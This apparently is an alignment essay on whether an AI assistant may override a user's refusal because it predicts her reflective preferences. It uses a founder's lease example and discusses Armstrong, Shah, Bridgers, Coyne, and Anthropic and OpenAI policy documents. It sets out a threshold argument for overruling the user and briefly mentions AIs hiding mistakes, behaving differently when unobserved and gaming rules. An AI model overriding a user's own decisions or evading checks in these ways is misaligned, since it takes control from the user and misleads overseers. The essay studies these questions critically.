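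Confidence alone doesn't settle what to do. Let p be the probability that she would want the figures on reflection. Suppose that keeping quiet costs her 30 if she would have wanted them, that going through them costs her 10 if she wouldn't, and that overruling her costs 6 in either case. The assistant should overrule her only if

30p > 10(1 − p) + 6,

which means p > 0.4. So at 75% it should mention the losses despite her refusal, and at 27% it should write the email. If she were only renting a market stall for a weekend, keeping quiet might cost her 3, and then no level of confidence would justify overruling her.

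These figures are invented, and somebody has to choose the real ones. If the system takes them from its model of the ideal founder, one mistake about her can both make it more confident and make overruling her seem less harmful. It would be safer for the founder to choose them herself, perhaps by telling the system in advance how often it may repeat a warning.

### Asking instead of predicting

Armstrong once argued that a powerful AI would need an almost complete grasp of human values, including how to extend them to situations where they give no clear answer. By his account, Shah thought much less would be enough. A "well-motivated" AI can ask people what they prefer, as long as it presents the options and their consequences informatively. If their answers depend on how it words the question, it should ask how they want to be asked. The founder might say yes to "Shall I check the lease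 for risks?" and no to "Shall I question your decision?". The assistant would then tell her that her answer depends on the wording and let her choose which question it should go by.

Armstrong compared this to a scaled-up version of informed consent and thought it potentially powerful. But he doubted that the procedure would be safe unless the AI also had good motives. A malevolent AI would look for ways to follow the rule while defeating its purpose, and an AI that cared only about following the rule might fill the universe with imitation humans who kept giving it feedback.

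Even a well-motivated AI has to know when to ask. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that plans to move six centimetres to the right. Asking permission would normally be pointless, but it is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The AI also has to know when to ask people how a question should be worded. Designers could require this whenever the AI could get any answer it liked by choosing its words, but a very persuasive AI might have that ability from the start. It would then have to discuss the wording of every question, even about moving six centimetres. Armstrong concluded that asking works best for an AI that already understands people's values well, including their extrapolated values.

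A commenter replied that people help each other all the time without knowing each other's extrapolated preferences. The commenter argued that a person, Alice, could probably help even an alien if she first learned how it thinks and acted very cautiously until then. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong answered that if the alien were different enough from humans, Alice would only be projecting human assumptions onto what it said and did. Despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the commenter found it surprising that even a very intelligent Alice couldn't learn how the alien thinks.

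For the founder's assistant, the commenter seems to be right. A model trained on a lot of human writing is already familiar with people, and it can tell that a lease matters more than six centimetres. The worry about wording is harder to dismiss, given how far AI systems can already shift people's opinions in conversation. Armstrong and Shah agreed that an AI needn't know all of human values if it starts with enough assumptions to work out the rest. They disagreed about whether a procedure for asking people could supply those assumptions. Armstrong suggested combining the two approaches, using other ways of learning values to make the AI good enough at asking, then using the answers to improve what it has learned.

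### Would a perfect prediction make people unnecessary?

Asking people takes time, which raises the question of whether a system that can predict their answer still needs to ask. Sophie Bridgers, who worked on the fact-checking experiments with Gemini, debated this with a commenter. She, Shah and two colleagues had written that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values, and the commenter disagreed. Bridgers said that people can certainly be wrong about what they value or what follows from it, especially when they are rushed. But she argued that something is a human value only if humans hold it, and that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, cannot be in line with human values. She accepted that "accurate" was misleading and said instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values.

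The commenter agreed with that but disagreed with the plan to improve people's judgements through expert advice, deliberation and AI assistance. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on fairly arbitrary things, such as what they happen to read. Some may also regard snap judgements as an important part of being human. The commenter wanted AI to learn an account of human values that holds up despite our inconsistency. If people wanted a committee to review the AI's decisions, an AI that could accurately predict the committee's verdict could use its prediction without the committee having to meet. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

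Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. She thought people would have to check them at first and then continue checking, though less often, because values change and a system can drift. A capable system might also behave differently when it detects that nobody is checking. These are strong reasons not to rely on predictions yet, but they are all reasons to doubt the predictor, and they would gradually weaken if it had an excellent record over many years.

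Her definition doesn't protect the founder's refusal either. It refers to what people would endorse under the best conditions, and the assistant predicts that under those conditions the founder would want the figures. If people matter only as a source of information, a good enough prediction can replace them. To show that the founder should still make the final decision, we need a reason to listen to her that doesn't depend on how much she tells us.

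### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can have. They may *extend* the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, in which case their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not the verdict is correct.

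Developers have used raters in different ways. As Coyne reports, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. In jury learning, the developer models each rater separately, then chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

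What idealising does to a rating depends on the role. Coyne doesn't discuss idealised feedback, but the consequences are fairly easy to work out.

| Rater's role | What the rating is for | What idealising does |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Matching the developer's judgement | Helps only if it makes the rater better at guessing what the developer thinks |
| Evidence about facts | Finding the right answer | Usually helps, since time and information make people more accurate |
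| Evidence about a community's views | Measuring what people think now | Can spoil the measurement by recording views that nobody yet holds |
| Authority | Letting the raters decide | Takes the decision away from them, unless they chose the procedure |

In the 2022 OpenAI case, the raters' own idealised judgements were largely irrelevant. If a rater disagreed with the researchers after sleeping on her answer, the researchers had no reason to follow her. But when a rater checks the dose of a medicine, nobody should object to replacing her hasty answer with a careful one. The choice is harder when a developer wants to know whether people find the swear words in a pop song offensive. Coyne would treat their answers as evidence about community standards. A model of what those people would think after a year of reflection doesn't describe the community's standards today.

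Idealising people's judgements conflicts most clearly with treating those people as an authority. A parliament doesn't count the votes its members would have cast if they had read the briefing papers, and Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled votes strike many people as undemocratic for a similar reason. Members can, however, read the papers before they vote, or pass a rule that delays every vote by a day. Similarly, a developer can help raters judge better, or follow an idealising procedure that the raters have adopted. But a developer who replaces their verdict afterwards with a prediction of a better one is no longer treating them as an authority, even if the prediction is correct.

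Coyne thinks raters acquire authority as a group, when they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by them. A single rater doesn't have it just because a developer hired her. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and thinks it suits politically contested questions, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The founder represents nobody, but her refusal counts because the lease and the savings are hers, whether or not she is a good judge of shops. Owning them doesn't entitle her to decide how the assistant treats other people.

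One person can therefore have several roles in a single conversation. The assistant should treat her belief that the shop will break even as rather weak evidence, but her decision not to discuss the matter as authoritative, or nearly so. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities instead of one overall preference, and choosing raters and instructions to suit each quality. That takes more work, and someone with the standing to do so must still decide how to weigh the qualities against each other.

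Coyne leaves style largely to the developer, who owns the product and has a reputation to protect. This is reasonable for an assistant's default tone, but less so once the founder has asked for gentleness.

A developer may also be unclear in public about which role it has given people. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", where a company advertises that it defers to raters but keeps most of the control, so that it seems less responsible for any harm. Idealised feedback would make this easier, because a company could predict what its raters would endorse on reflection, train on the prediction, and announce that the public had chosen the result.

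### Doing without idealised judgements

The assistant may not need to know what the founder would want on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. Preferences change over time and with context, and people often construct them on the spot from reasons and values that a single score leaves out. Some values can't be measured on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

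A good accountant tells a client that her plan loses money on every sale, without first working out whether she would endorse hearing it after a year with a demanding mentor. If the client has heard the warning and still wants help with the letter to the landlord, the accountant helps. An assistant that followed this standard would behave sensibly without modelling the founder's ideal self, and the founder would know what to expect from it. There would also be less temptation to explain away her refusals, because the standard sets a point at which the assistant stops warning her.

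The proposal would also change what developers ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A rater who enjoys the flattering reply might still say no if asked, "Is this what a good adviser would tell her?" That answer is a stated judgement, and it may be close to what she would say about the reply on reflection.

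But even with roles, we still have to decide whose judgement counts. An accountant and an old friend would treat the founder differently, and a general-purpose assistant is often asked to act as both. The people who negotiate the standards can also be as hasty and ill-informed as any other raters. If we trust their agreement only when they have had time and good information, we are idealising again, this time a public rule instead of one person's wishes. This seems an improvement, because people can read, challenge and change a rule much more easily than a prediction about their own minds.

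One could also accept the flaws in people's ratings for now. In an informal online discussion of RLHF, one participant was fairly relaxed about the risk that biased feedback will teach AI biased values. He thought an AI aligned with the values in people's stated preferences would still keep us safe, and would give us time to work out our true values or to build an AI that could do so for us.

This is plausible for disasters that almost anyone would object to without reflection, such as an AI poisoning a reservoir. But the argument assumes that people can see what they are approving, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments raters rewarded systems for hiding mistakes. It also assumes that a system with biased values will let people correct it later. If people have learned to like being told that everything is fine, their stated preferences may favour removing the checks that would reveal problems.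 And the extra time does little for the founder, who has only one lot of savings.

### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents address people's better judgement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, refers to reflection most directly when it discusses reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user who asks for code, for instance, may be happy never to learn to write it herself. If she has said that she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account, which is a simple use of a meta-preference. Claude may also infer that relying on it isn't in her interest.

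Elsewhere Anthropic limits such inferences. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It should respect a user's right to decide "about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the way the user wants. In the lease example, Claude would mention the losses and then write the email. But Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing, and it admits that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users.

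The firmest rule about deferring is Anthropic's instruction that Claude not undermine legitimate human oversight of AI "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and Claude's values may be flawed in ways it can't see. The company says explicitly that this doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say, but the same reason applies to users. A model that could be wrong about ethics could also be wrong about what the founder would want on reflection, and her refusal is one of the few things that could reveal the mistake.

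OpenAI puts more emphasis on choice. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it aims "to maximize users' autonomy" as far as this is safe and feasible, and sets some defaults that users can change. Idealised judgements are well suited to setting such defaults. For example, the assistant could be candid by default, because most people would want that on reflection, and the founder could still ask it not to be.

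OpenAI doesn't always look for a reflective judgement, however. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 the company shortened the default time one of its models spends thinking, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Some of those users might have preferred the slower answer if they had seen both. They could choose a longer setting, but OpenAI accidentally shortened that one too and didn't restore it until February, so for a few weeks even people who had asked for more thinking got less.

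Some other OpenAI rules leave users no choice. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language or behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. Suppose the founder now talks to the assistant every evening instead of seeing her friends, and says she is happy with that. Anthropic's test depends on whether she would endorse this on reflection, but OpenAI's rule applies either way, which makes it a designer-chosen limit as described earlier.

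Her word may deserve less weight here than over the lease, because the evenings with the assistant may have helped to produce her contentment with them. But a system with a mistaken model of her would conclude the same thing. She can at least read OpenAI's fixed rule and argue with it, whereas she may never learn what an assistant has assumed she would say on reflection. An assistant that applies Anthropic's test could give her much the same chance by telling her why it thinks she would object and treating her answer as a reason to change its mind.
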